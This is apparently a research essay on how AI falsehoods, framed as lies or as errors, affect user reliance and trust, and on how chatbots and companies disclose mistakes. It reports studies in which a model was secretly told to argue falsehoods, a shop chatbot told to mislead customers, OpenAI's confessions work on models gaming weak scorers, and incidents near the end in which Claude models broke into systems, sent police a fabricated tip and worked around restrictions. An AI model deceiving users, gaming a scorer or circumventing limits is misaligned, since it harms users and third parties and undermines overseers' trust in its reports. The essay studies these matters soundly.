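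In principle, then, even a lie should not make the customer doubt everything. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, whom one can trust about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. But tracking a source's motives takes effort, and they note that people often rely on a general impression of whether someone is trustworthy. A customer who does this would also doubt the advice about suede. She might doubt it after an error too if nobody told her the cause, since she would not know where else to expect mistakes.

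Knowing about a motive to lie may not make people much more skeptical of an answer that sounds good. *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings* describes an experiment in which people judged whether statements about sexual harassment were true. Hearing that the speaker had a motive to lie generally made people less inclined to believe a statement, but not when the statement was of high quality. If this also holds for chatbots, people might still believe a fluent, detailed answer after learning that the chatbot had been instructed to sell them something.

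### An adviser that is always wrong

The most direct evidence on reliance comes from four experiments by Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to the same size. The questions were hard enough that participants got only about half right, as they would by guessing.

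Each participant then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", which in the first three experiments was the language model GPT-4.5. Hidden instructions specified which answer the model should argue for and allowed it to make things up. In the first four conversations, a *helpful* model always argued for the right answer, an *unhelpful* one always argued for the wrong answer, and a *mixed* one did each half of the time. In the fifth, the model always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

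The unhelpful model's false answers count as strategic deception as Jones and Bergen define it, because the model could answer correctly without the instruction.

Participants learned the right answer after every conversation in the first experiment (123 students) and never in the second (128 students). In both, the fifth question was one that the participant had been very unsure about. The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, and some of them got a one-line hint instead of a conversation. Its fifth question was the one that the participant had answered *correctly* with the most confidence, so the model was always arguing for a falsehood. The table shows how often participants who had conversations switched to the model's answer.

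| Fifth question | Feedback on earlier answers | Helpful model | Mixed model | Unhelpful model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant was unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Participant was unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Participant was sure and right | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| Participant was sure and right | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

With feedback, a model's bad record clearly reduced reliance on it. Without feedback, the record made no detectable difference, and the unhelpful model's apparent lead in the last row could easily be chance (p = .351). Bad advice did little to deter the participants in Colombatto's experiment either.

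Jones and colleagues found that people relied heavily on the model from the first conversation, and that feedback mainly reduced this reliance when the model had been wrong. They had expected people to start out cautious and to trust a helpful model more as it proved itself. The result looks like Levine's default, with the feedback as the trigger. The instructions had warned everyone that the adviser might not always be correct and told them to think critically, but that general warning evidently didn't have the same effect.

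#### Noticing a falsehood without doubting its source

People who got no feedback still showed some discernment. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, the model won 81% of its disagreements with these participants when it argued for the right answer and 48% when it argued for the wrong one. Across all the experiments, people who had the right answer were harder to mislead when they were more confident. The researchers estimate that a false argument would persuade 82% of people who were 50% confident in a right answer and 60% of those who were 90% confident.

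This fits the theory of epistemic vigilance, which holds that people compare claims with their own beliefs. But the participants who had resisted the unhelpful model's earlier falsehoods did not become more reluctant to follow it on the fifth question, so their vigilance about the content did not extend to the source. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough of their own answers to keep them, but not to conclude that the model was unreliable.

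Confidence is also a poor defence because it is often misplaced. When participants were at least 90% confident in an answer, they were wrong 45% of the time. And people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know. The customer, for example, would have had no reason to ask about the deadline if she had been sure of it.

### Rating an adviser as unreliable and following it anyway

After the first experiment, participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to follow the adviser's recommendations in a real situation. The unhelpful model scored 2.5 and the helpful one 4.1. Participants also realised that the unhelpful model had often been wrong, yet they had followed it on 61% of the fifth questions.

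A simple calculation shows how odd this is. Suppose that a participant begins with no idea how reliable the adviser is and treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After it has been wrong four times out of four, the chance that its next answer is right is:

(0 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 17%

Each question had only two answers, so an adviser that people knew to be reliably wrong would be nearly as useful as one they knew to be reliably right. A participant with no view of her own should have picked whichever answer the adviser argued against.

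The gap may be smaller than it looks, for three reasons. Participants were so unsure about the fifth question that about 40% would have switched answers by chance, the researchers estimated. They also gave their ratings after feedback on the fifth answer, so many had just seen the adviser fail again. And nobody paid them for correct answers, so they lost no money by following a bad adviser.

The rest of the gap probably comes from the arguments. In the third experiment, some participants received only a hint, a single line stating that one of the answers was correct. Among people who had learned that their adviser was always wrong, 6% followed a hint and 21% followed the model after a conversation. The 21% was not clearly above chance, but averaged over all groups, conversations were much more persuasive than hints (42% against 17%). A person can distrust an adviser in general and still find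 its latest explanation convincing. Researchers who ask only about trust can therefore overestimate how much a falsehood changes behaviour.

Conversations in which the model flattered the participant also ended in agreement more often, even when the researchers counted only flattery in its first message. The researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the agreement. People who disliked effortful thinking were somewhat easier to persuade, but those who claimed expertise in the subject were no harder to persuade.

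### Did people think that the adviser had lied?

Jones and colleagues also asked participants how likely it was that the adviser had made errors or had incorrect information, and how likely it was that someone had intentionally instructed it to argue for an incorrect answer. These are close to the stale-page and protect-sales explanations. After the first experiment, the average ratings out of 7 were:

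| Adviser | Made errors | Instructed to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Mixed | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Unhelpful | 5.7 | 5.9 |

The researchers conclude that people are poor at telling ignorance from malice. The ratings fit that conclusion but don't quite establish it. Participants rated the two explanations separately, so someone could rate both highly because they couldn't decide, or because they thought the adviser was both badly informed and badly instructed. Asking participants to choose one explanation would have separated these two cases.

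The experiment itself may also have caused some of the suspicion. The consent form told participants that the study involved some deception. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, which defends truth-default theory, points out that asking people about deception brings it to mind. The 5.9 may therefore overstate how many participants suspected the adviser while they were talking to it. In ordinary use, where no one asks, the figure could be lower still.

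In the third experiment, participants who received no feedback rated the unhelpful model as more deceptive than the helpful one (p < .001), although they did not judge it to have been wrong significantly more often. They still followed it at least as often as the helpful model. This hints that suspicion of intent does not have a strong effect on reliance.

The evidence is limited because participants rated deceptiveness only at the end, and the second experiment found no such difference in the ratings. When participants did receive feedback, they relied less on the unhelpful model and thought it both more mistaken and more deceptive, so either belief could explain the lower reliance.

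### Human advisers

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with people recruited to play the adviser. All the decision-makers received feedback, and the adviser was either always right or right half of the time during the first four conversations. A perfect record increased reliance on the model much more than on a person. On the fifth question, decision-makers followed the model 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% of the time if it had been right half of the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

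One possible reason is that people expect machines to be consistent, so they take a machine's record as a better guide to its next answer. But the experiment didn't tell participants what their adviser was, and 53% of those who had a human adviser thought it was an AI. Those who thought so were about as easy to persuade as those who didn't.

The quality of the explanations is a more likely reason. The model's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers'. Even when assigned the right answer, human advisers said something false in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the model. One human adviser claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. A participant who learns that such an adviser's answer was right may think the adviser was just lucky.

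However, participants did not see the model as more dishonest than the human adviser. They thought the helpful human and the helpful model were about equally likely to have been instructed to mislead them (3.5 out of 7 for both). The ratings for the mixed human and the mixed model did not differ significantly either.

### Errors that nobody would take for lies

The unhelpful model's falsehoods were deliberate, so comparing them with plain failures would be useful. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 American adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex.

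Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Participants therefore did best by bidding what the chance was worth to them, which makes the bids a good measure of reliance.

| Failures seen out of ten | Average bid | Value of the chance at that success rate |
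|---|---|---|
| One | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| Three | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| Five | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The last column is the success rate multiplied by 50 cents. It ignores the effort of writing instructions for the tool and the risk of writing bad ones, which may be why all the bids were lower. People noticed the errors and lowered their bids, but only by 6 cents between the first row and the last, while the value fell by 20 cents.

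Anthis and colleagues expected failures on simple diagrams to do more damage, because a tool that fails at something easy seems unpredictable. Bids averaged 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, not a significant difference. Participants' stated expectations of AI were again slightly more sensitive than their behavior. They fell slightly more after easy failures, though the difference was significant only on a one-tailed test (p = .036).

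This result gives some support to the idea that an ordinary error doesn't make people doubt everything. If a surprising failure at a simple task had made people doubt the whole tool, the average bid should have dropped further. But an average over several tasks can't show whether people avoided the tool specifically for diagrams like those it had got wrong, as the prediction about errors requires.

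#### When the error comes and how much it matters

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, varied the seriousness and timing of a single error. Their 364 participants, acting either as military operators looking for security risks or as moderators protecting children on social media, watched an AI classify 14 images. In most groups the AI raised one false alarm, either serious or minor, at the beginning, at the end or somewhere in between. The other participants saw no error.

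At the end, participants rated their trust from 1 to 5, with an average of 3.03 in the serious-error groups and 3.27 in the minor-error groups. Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a serious error came last, compared with 3.35 when a minor error came last. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

The effect of timing came mostly from the military scenario. In the social media scenario, no comparison between groups was significant. When the researchers excluded people who had seen no error, the combined effect of timing and seriousness also became uncertain (p = .08). A late error may be fresher in people's minds when they fill in the questionnaire. An early one is followed by 13 correct classifications, during which people's view of the system can recover.

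The false deadline was the last thing the customer learned about the chatbot, and it cost her the price of a pair of shoes. Based on these results, her stated trust should be at its lowest when she complains. But Freel and colleagues measured only stated trust, and Jones's participants showed that it can be only loosely connected with what people do. Many of Freel's participants wanted a person to check the classifier's decisions, but the experiment gave them no way to check anything.

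### Why so little is known about checking

Relying less on a chatbot is different from checking it. A person might ignore an answer without looking anything up, or might look it up, find it correct and rely on it with better reason. Jones and colleagues told participants not to use Google or textbooks, so the experiments could not show whether anyone would have checked another source after feedback.

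Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed the evidence on systems that people take to be speaking for an organisation, like the shop's chatbot. They distinguish reliance from two earlier steps. *Skepticism* is recognising that an answer may be wrong, and *verification* is comparing it with another source. Verification can fail, for example if the customer searches the shop's website and finds the same outdated page.

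All 18 studies in their table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine scepticism. Researchers often try to make people more sceptical and then measure only whether they relied less, so we have to guess whether people became more sceptical or checked more. Most of the studies also concern search engines, quizzes or medical advice rather than an organisation's own chatbot. Self-reports can't replace measurements of checking either. In Zhan's survey, most users said they had continued to use ChatGPT after a misleading answer, but this doesn't show whether they checked it more.

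The review contains some evidence about where people direct their doubt. A standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change whether medical students took its diagnostic advice. Another intervention made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular falsehoods. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail, however, helped people catch more of its errors in three kinds of task.

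This fits the idea that knowing the cause of an error helps people check the right answers. It also casts some doubt on Willison's proposal to warn people that ChatGPT will lie to them, since that warning is general too. But none of those studies compared "it lies" with "it makes mistakes". Blanchard and colleagues found no study that varied only the subject matter of the answers, so it is unknown whether people check some kinds of answer more than others.

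The answer matters beyond the individual user. Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, argues that people are honest largely because others might catch them being dishonest. If customers rarely check what a shop's chatbot tells them, the shop has less reason to make sure the chatbot is honest.

### The missing experiment

No experiment seems to have presented the same AI falsehood to some people as a lie and to others as an error, then recorded how often they checked later answers. Several come close. Kox and colleagues varied the explanation for the same explosion but couldn't measure reliance. Sebo and colleagues measured retaliation rather than reliance after an apparent accident or an apparent choice. Turel and Cui varied the cause of an error and measured reliance on later advice, but none of the causes was an intention to mislead.

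The refund story could supply the missing test. Participants would use a working shop chatbot to answer customers' questions and earn money for each correct answer. Early on, everyone would receive the same false deadline, lose the same small sum and see the real deadline. They would then read one of three notes:

- The chatbot had used last year's policy page.
- The shop had instructed the chatbot to protect sales, and it had the right deadline.
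- The answer was wrong, with no cause given.

The note should come from the experimenters, because an explanation from the chatbot could also come across as an apology or a confession, and people might not believe it. A fourth group would get a correct deadline at the start, to show how much people check when nothing has gone wrong.

Everyone would then ask about exchange deadlines, whether a jacket is waterproof and how to clean suede. Some of the chatbot's answers would be false. For each answer, participants could accept it, pay a few cents to look it up, or ignore the chatbot and guess. The computer would record each choice, so the study could distinguish checking the chatbot's answers from giving up on it.

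If suspicion depends on the motive, people who read about the sales instruction should check the claim about the jacket more often than those who read about the old page, but both groups should check the exchange deadline. If suspicion becomes a general impression of dishonesty, the first group should also check the advice about suede. If the cause makes little difference to behaviour, as the third Jones experiment hints, the two groups should check about equally often even though they rate the chatbot's honesty very differently.

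The experiment should offer an independent reference source, such as a consumer organisation's database. Someone who thinks the shop is dishonest may see no point in paying to read the shop's own policy page, and so would check less because they are more suspicious. Questions about whether the chatbot lied should wait until the end, since they could make everyone suspicious.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose 30% of people check the claim about the jacket after reading about the old page and 40% do after reading about the sales instruction. If each person makes one decision, researchers would need about 350 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing whether the difference is larger for the jacket than for the suede would take more people or more questions.

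## How should an AI system tell users about its own mistakes?

A good disclosure leaves users relying on the system as much as its reliability justifies, which can mean less than before. The evidence favours giving the correct answer early, saying which other answers the same fault could have affected, and pointing to a source that users can check. An apology seems to add little. Explaining the cause can restore a lot of trust, but this is good only if the explanation is true and someone has fixed the problem.

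Raising trust is the wrong test of a message from a system that is still unreliable, but most experiments on trust repair use it. The customer with the shoes can reasonably ask the chatbot about deadlines again if the shop has deleted last year's policy page. But if the shop has only programmed the chatbot to apologize, a message that wins back her trust may cost her money again.

### Whether and when to speak up

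The mistakes most worth reporting are those users haven't noticed, because without feedback people may keep following even a chatbot that is always wrong. A report from the system or its owner may be their only warning.

Timing probably matters more than wording. Suppose the shop finds the old page on day 20. Even a plainly worded correction of the chatbot's answer that day leaves the customer ten days to return the shoes. A correction after two months comes too late for her to return them. None of the experiments described so far seems to compare a system that reports its own mistake with one that waits for the user to find it, so the case for correcting early rests on the harm it prevents rather than on any measured effect on trust.

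Somebody has to notice a mistake before users can be told about it. *Who's Sorry Now* cites earlier work listing what a system must be able to do to apologise well, and detecting the offence comes first. A chatbot that has read an old page has no sign that anything is wrong. The shop is better placed to act because, once it finds the page, it can search its records for every customer who was given a deadline from that page.

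A system can also warn people by expressing doubt before anyone knows whether an answer is wrong. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on a model's answer to a trivia question when it began with different phrases. They relied on it 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% after "I would answer it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences between phrases could be chance, but the gap between doubt and certainty is far too large for that. If the chatbot had told the customer "I'm not sure, maybe it's 14 days", she might well have opened the policy page.

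### What was wrong and what else it affects

If an AI system tells users only that one answer was wrong, they have to guess how far the problem extends. *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) showed one way users do this. The researchers asked 300 people to judge whether an AI had named images correctly. Half saw shapes and half saw animals. Some images were familiar, such as a circle or a horse, while others were obscure animals or invented shapes. Participants caught most of the AI's errors on familiar images but did no better than chance on the unfamiliar ones.

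Participants used the AI's answers about familiar images to judge the answers they couldn't check. The odds that a participant accepted the AI's name for an unfamiliar image were about 1.6 times as high if it had just named a familiar one correctly. Judging this way is misleading unless the AI is equally good at both. Similarly, the customer has seen one wrong deadline and doesn't know what that implies about the AI's answers on jackets. The AI could save her from guessing by saying, "Other answers about returns and exchanges since April may also be wrong."

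A study of failure descriptions by Cabrera and others, included in the review by Blanchard and colleagues, gives some support for this. Knowing where an AI tended to fail helped people rely on it more appropriately and catch more of its errors. This is only one study, and whoever writes such a description has to know where the system fails. The shop knows this unusually well after finding an old page.

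The first account of a problem's extent can be wrong. In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan relied on an AI-run search that missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

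Anthropic explains that it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. That seems reasonable, as long as the first report describes what the search covered. A shop could likewise write on day 20 to the customers it has identified so far and tell them it is still looking.

### Why it happened

The strongest evidence for explaining the cause of a mistake comes from an experiment by Pareek and colleagues. For every participant, their AI named 80% of the first ten images correctly, 20% of the next ten and 80% of the last ten. Before the last ten, four groups each read a different message, in which the AI apologised, denied responsibility, promised to do better or announced an update to its underlying model. A fifth group read no message.

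The table shows how far each group's final trust was above or below that of the group that read no message, on a 7-point scale. The figures are calculated from the differences the paper reports between pairs of messages.

| Message | Shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Update notice | +0.71 | +0.72 |
| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Promise | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |

Only the update notice did reliably better than silence. The apology did reliably better than the denial, but its advantage over silence could be due to chance. With 30 people for each message in each task, the estimates are rough, though the same messages ranked first, second and last in both tasks.

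The notice probably worked because it implied that the mistakes had a cause that no longer existed. One participant wrote that they were less suspicious that the AI was "intentionally providing incorrect answers". The denial made some people more suspicious. They had seen the AI get ordinary shapes and animals wrong and thought it was deceptive to claim otherwise.

The notice may have raised trust more than the AI's accuracy justified. Participants who read it ended up trusting the AI more than they had after the first ten images, when it had been exactly as accurate. The researchers had scripted the AI's answers, so there was also no real update. Because accuracy always improved after the message, the experiment can't show how long people would keep trusting a system after an update that fixed nothing. It also compared the messages by participants' trust ratings rather than by how often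 they followed the AI.

In the refund case, the equivalent of an update notice is "The shop has deleted the old page". The customer needs this as well as the cause, because if she learns only that the chatbot was using last year's policy, she won't know whether it still is.

### Who is answerable and who should apologise

When a shop's chatbot says "I gave you the wrong deadline," it doesn't mention the shop. Naming the shop tells the customer where to complain and who can give her money back. It would also fit what many people already believe. *Who's Sorry Now* asked participants how much control chatbots have over what they do and how responsible they are for it. In their explanations, 39% described chatbots as mere program code, and 31% pointed to the people who make or use them. The shop would lose little by accepting responsibility, because a tribunal could hold it responsible anyway,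 as one did with Air Canada. But none of these studies tests whether naming the company in a disclosure changes how people react.

An apology is a weaker part of the message. Its effect in Pareek's experiment was small and uncertain, like the average effect in the robot experiments, so a company shouldn't replace information with an apology. The apology should also be short. When participants in *Who's Sorry Now* rejected an apology that dwelt on the user's feelings, their most common complaint was that it contained unnecessary material (14%). A few found it patronising or grovelling.

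If somebody is to apologise, it should be the shop, whose staff can regret the mistake and offer a refund.

### Whether to say "I"

An AI that says "I'm not sure" can affect users differently from one that says "it's not clear." Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, had 404 Americans answer eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most had help from a fictional AI search engine, which was right about only half of the questions. In two groups, the AI expressed doubt about half of its answers, using the first person in one group and impersonal wording in the other. It expressed doubt about right answers as often as wrong ones, so users couldn't use the doubt to judge accuracy.

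| Outcome | AI never expressed doubt | "I'm not sure, but..." | "It's not clear, but..." | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 81% | 75% | 78% | 58% |
| Answered correctly | 64% | 73% | 68% | 74% |
| Willingness to use the system (out of 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | Not asked |

People with no AI never saw its answers, so their 58% is how often they happened to agree with it. They were also more accurate than people whose AI never expressed doubt, which is unsurprising because that AI was often wrong. First-person doubt recovered most of the lost accuracy. It also made people less willing to use the system, which seems right for a system that is wrong half of the time. Impersonal doubt had no reliable effect on any of these averages.

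Separating the AI's confident answers from its doubtful ones changes the results. People who read impersonal doubt ("it's not clear") agreed with 85% of the confident answers and 71% of the doubtful ones. People who read first-person doubt ("I'm not sure") agreed with 80% and 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. When a confident answer was wrong, the first-person group got 44% of the questions right, but the impersonal group got only 33%.

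First-person doubt therefore seems to have made people more careful with the whole system, while impersonal doubt made them more careful mainly with the answers it was attached to. People's explanations are consistent with this, as 21% of the first-person group put the doubt down to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. This interpretation is only a hypothesis, because Kim and colleagues didn't design the experiment to test it. The difference doesn't seem to depend on people seeing the system as a person, because "I" did not make the AI seem more human-like.

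If the hypothesis is right, the wording should match the fault. An old policy page affects a limited set of answers, so "The policy page behind this answer was out of date" would limit the customer's doubt to those answers. A chatbot that often misreads documents has a general weakness, so "I sometimes misread policies" would rightly make the customer more cautious about everything it reads. This assumes people react to a report of a past mistake as they do to doubt about a current answer, which nobody seems to have tested.

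Expressing doubt is also a useful warning only if the doubt appears mainly on wrong answers. Kim and colleagues cite research in which the confidence and doubt that language models expressed matched their accuracy poorly. When correct answers came with impersonal expressions of doubt, participants' accuracy on those questions fell from 95% to 83%, so a chatbot that hedges at random will lead some people to reject correct answers.

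### What the user should check

Whether an answer is worth checking depends on what a mistake would cost as well as how likely one is. Suppose the shoes cost $80 and looking up the deadline takes the customer a minute or two, which she values at $1. If a wrong deadline would lose her the full price, she should look it up whenever the chance of error exceeds:

1 / 80 = 1.25%

For a $5 pair of laces, the threshold is 20%. So even a fairly good chatbot's answers about the shoes are worth checking, while a mediocre chatbot may be good enough for the laces. A disclosure such as "Please check any deadline before you let it pass" directs her attention to the expensive mistakes, whereas with "AI can make mistakes" she has to work out for herself which mistakes those are.

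The message should also make checking easy. *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* reports an experiment in which 308 people received AI answers with or without explanations and sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation can make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. The experiment tested explanations of answers, not of mistakes, but a fluent story about last year's policy might likewise make the customer feel that the matter is settled, so that she doesn't ask whether "30 days" is right.

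Users may not read a source even when the AI links to it. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people said they had used the linked sources for about two-thirds of the answers but clicked on a link for only about one-third. One participant explained that if a link's title agreed with the AI, the answer was probably right. Air Canada's link to the correct rule didn't prevent its dispute either. A link should preferably lead to the exact relevant line, in a source that doesn't depend on the same faulty document as the AI's answer.

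### Four messages about one deadline

Suppose that the chatbot read an old page and that the shop discovers this on day 20. The chatbot could send the customer any of these messages:

| Type of message | Wording |
|---|---|
| Bare correction | "The return deadline for your shoes is 30 days, not 14." |
| Apology | "I'm so sorry. I gave you the wrong return deadline. It is 30 days, not 14." |
| Causal explanation | "The return deadline is 30 days, not 14. My answer came from last year's policy, which the shop has now deleted from my documents." |
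| Correction with a source | "The return deadline is 30 days, not 14. Your order confirmation shows the last day on which you can return the shoes." |

All four let her return the shoes in time, which is most of what she needs. No experiment seems to have compared them directly, so their other effects are predictions based on separate studies.

The bare correction gives her only the mistake to judge the chatbot by. If she reasons like Pareek's participants, she will trust its other answers less, including those the old page couldn't have affected. But she may also appreciate the brevity, as did most people who chose the plainest apology in *Who's Sorry Now*.

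The apology might restore slightly more trust, especially if she thinks chatbots can feel. But it gives her no reason to expect better answers, so any extra trust would be unfounded. It is unknown whether the apology would change how likely she is to check the next deadline.

The causal explanation would probably restore the most trust, as the update notice did. She would be right to trust the chatbot more, because the shop has removed the cause of the mistake. The explanation also helps her work out which other answers to doubt. If it were false, it would do more harm than the other messages, because it would lead her to trust the chatbot more.

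The correction with a source may do less to build her trust in the chatbot, but she can act without trusting it. If the new deadline were also wrong, this message would give her the best chance of finding out, though it would not help her judge the chatbot's other answers.

The weaknesses are easy to repair by combining the messages:

> The return deadline for your shoes is 30 days, not 14, so you can return them until 12 June. The 14-day deadline came from last year's policy, which the shop had left among this chatbot's documents and has now deleted. Other answers since 1 April about returns or exchanges may also be wrong. The shop is responsible and apologises. Your order confirmation shows the correct deadline.

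This is long for a chat window, and length was the most common complaint about explanatory apologies. The deadline and the last day for returns should come first, in case she reads no further.

### Calling a choice an error

The combined message would be a lie if the shop had told the chatbot to protect sales. It would probably still work, because people in the military game, and apparently in the driving simulator, reacted better to what looked like an error than to an admitted choice or lie. A company that wants to keep customers' trust therefore has a reason to describe every falsehood as an error.

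A notice about a mistake can mislead users without saying anything false. After removing the sales instruction, the shop could truthfully announce, "We have updated our chatbot, which sometimes gave the wrong return deadline." Pareek's results suggest that such a notice could restore trust and ease suspicion of intent, even though the suspicion would be correct in this case. The customer would have no reason to doubt the chatbot's earlier sales advice, which the same instruction may have distorted.

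Before anyone calls the chatbot's answer an "error", the shop can ask it the same question without the sales instruction. If the answer changes, the shop should say that the instruction was responsible. If nobody has run the test, the shop should say that the cause is unknown.

An honest message about the sales instruction might read:

> The return deadline is 30 days, not 14. The shop had instructed this chatbot to protect sales, and the chatbot gave you a shorter deadline although it had the right one. The shop has removed the instruction. Please check any answer it has given you since 1 April that affected what you bought or kept.

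A shop would lose more trust by admitting that it instructed its AI system to say something false than by calling the falsehood an error. But the customer would have good reason to trust the shop less, even after it removed the instruction, because the people who wrote it still run the shop. Since the shop writes the message and would lose trust by being honest, somebody outside the shop may need to be able to inspect its instructions and records.

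### Regret that users imagine

Apologies may work better on people who think a machine can feel, so designers have a reason to encourage that belief with a warm voice or phrases such as "I feel terrible about this".

Even a plain apology may encourage people a little to see an AI as human-like. Pareek and colleagues didn't try to make their AI human-like, but some participants said they trusted it again because it seemed to regret its mistakes. Others said that an AI has no feelings and that the apology did nothing for them. The researchers conclude that apologising itself led people to see the AI as human-like. They base this on participants' comments rather than on a measure of how much mind participants saw in the AI before and after the apology, so some may already have seen it as human-like.

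A brief "Sorry, that was wrong" can fairly be defended as a convention. People who hear a recorded apology on a telephone line don't imagine that the recording feels bad, so the words mislead nobody. The defence is weak when an apology works because the listener believes the system regrets its mistake. If the system feels nothing, the customer's renewed trust depends on a false belief that the company encouraged, and that belief is no evidence about whether the next deadline will be right.

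The safest course for a company is to apologise in its own name and leave out claims about the chatbot's feelings. It would lose little, because the extra trust gained when users imagine that the chatbot feels regret is probably small.

### Asking the model what went wrong

Users often ask a chatbot why it gave a false answer. It will usually produce a reason, but that reason may be no more reliable than the answer. In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments by Ufeoshi and colleagues, the reason models generated for apologising was to restore trust, but some then defected anyway. A shop that wants to know why its chatbot said 14 days should check which document the software retrieved instead of asking the chatbot.

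Training might make a model's reports about itself more reliable. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers a user, it receives a further instruction to write a *confession*, a separate report in which it lists the instructions its answer should have followed, judges whether the answer followed them and notes any doubts. During training, a separate scoring model rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting to a violation never reduces the reward for the main answer. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI researchers who compare this to an "anonymous tip line" where the model can turn itself in and keep what it gained from misbehaving.

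In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, as if it had counted. In the confession, the model admitted that the letter broke the rule and that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words.

In tests designed to make the model misbehave, it broke an instruction *and* failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This is not the share of violations that went unconfessed, which depends on how often the model misbehaved. If it broke instructions in 40% of cases, it confessed to 89% of its violations:

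1 − 4.4 / 40 = 0.89

If it broke them in only 10% of cases, it confessed to just 56%.

OpenAI also trained a model with a weak scoring model that it could fool. The model learned to exploit the scorer's weaknesses in its main answers, which became less accurate. Its confessions became more accurate, although the same scorer judged them, and it eventually confessed to nearly all its violations. OpenAI thinks this happened because an honest account, backed by evidence, is usually easier to produce than a consistent false one.

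This is promising evidence for cases where a model has some record of having broken a rule. But OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and used relatively little computation and data. It found that almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. Confessions would therefore help least with the old policy page, where the chatbot would have nothing to confess because it followed its instructions and repeated what the page said.

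Confessions are better suited to the case of the sales instruction, but they may not expose the false deadline. A confession reports whether the answer followed the model's instructions, and the chatbot did what the shop wanted when it misquoted the deadline. It would report a violation only if its training had taught it to treat honesty towards customers as one of its instructions. Even then, the customer might never see the report, because OpenAI presents confessions mainly as a tool for monitoring and diagnosing models. Its post includes no results on how users react to them.

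Confessions also focus more on whether a model broke a rule than on why. OpenAI suggests that a model's written reasoning may show how it reached an answer, and plans to combine that reasoning with confessions. For now, a disclosure should state whether someone has confirmed the cause from records or only the model has reported it.

### When the company makes the disclosure

Sometimes only the company can tell people what happened. In July 2026, a Claude model submitted a fabricated tip about an unsolved killing to the Philadelphia police. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the model presented itself as someone who might know about the case while running a test that involved randomly selected websites. The police weren't using Claude, so there was no conversation in which it could correct itself.

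Anthropic told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip* (2026). Two days later, the company published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which groups the model's actions into four kinds:

- It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
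- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

The report describes what kinds of action occurred, and the company contacted each government agency involved, which is more useful to an agency than a general warning. The evidence supports both practices, but the company contacted the police late. US authorities criticised it for taking two months to report the incident, and a false tip can waste investigators' time until someone corrects it.

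Anthropic left out the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and gave less detail than it otherwise would have. These are good reasons, but the omissions make it harder for outsiders to check Anthropic's judgement that the real-world impact was minimal. The shop would have less of a problem, because it can publish the dates and topics of its chatbot's wrong answers without naming any customers.

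The word "unintended" in the title also raises the problem of calling a choice an error. Readers can tell from it that Anthropic did not want these actions, but not whether the model was pursuing a goal when it got around a restriction. Phrases such as "working around" suggest that in some sense it was. Readers who see only the title may picture a malfunction, while those who read the list learn that some of the actions involved getting past a limit. Nobody seems to have measured how much this affects their trust in Claude.
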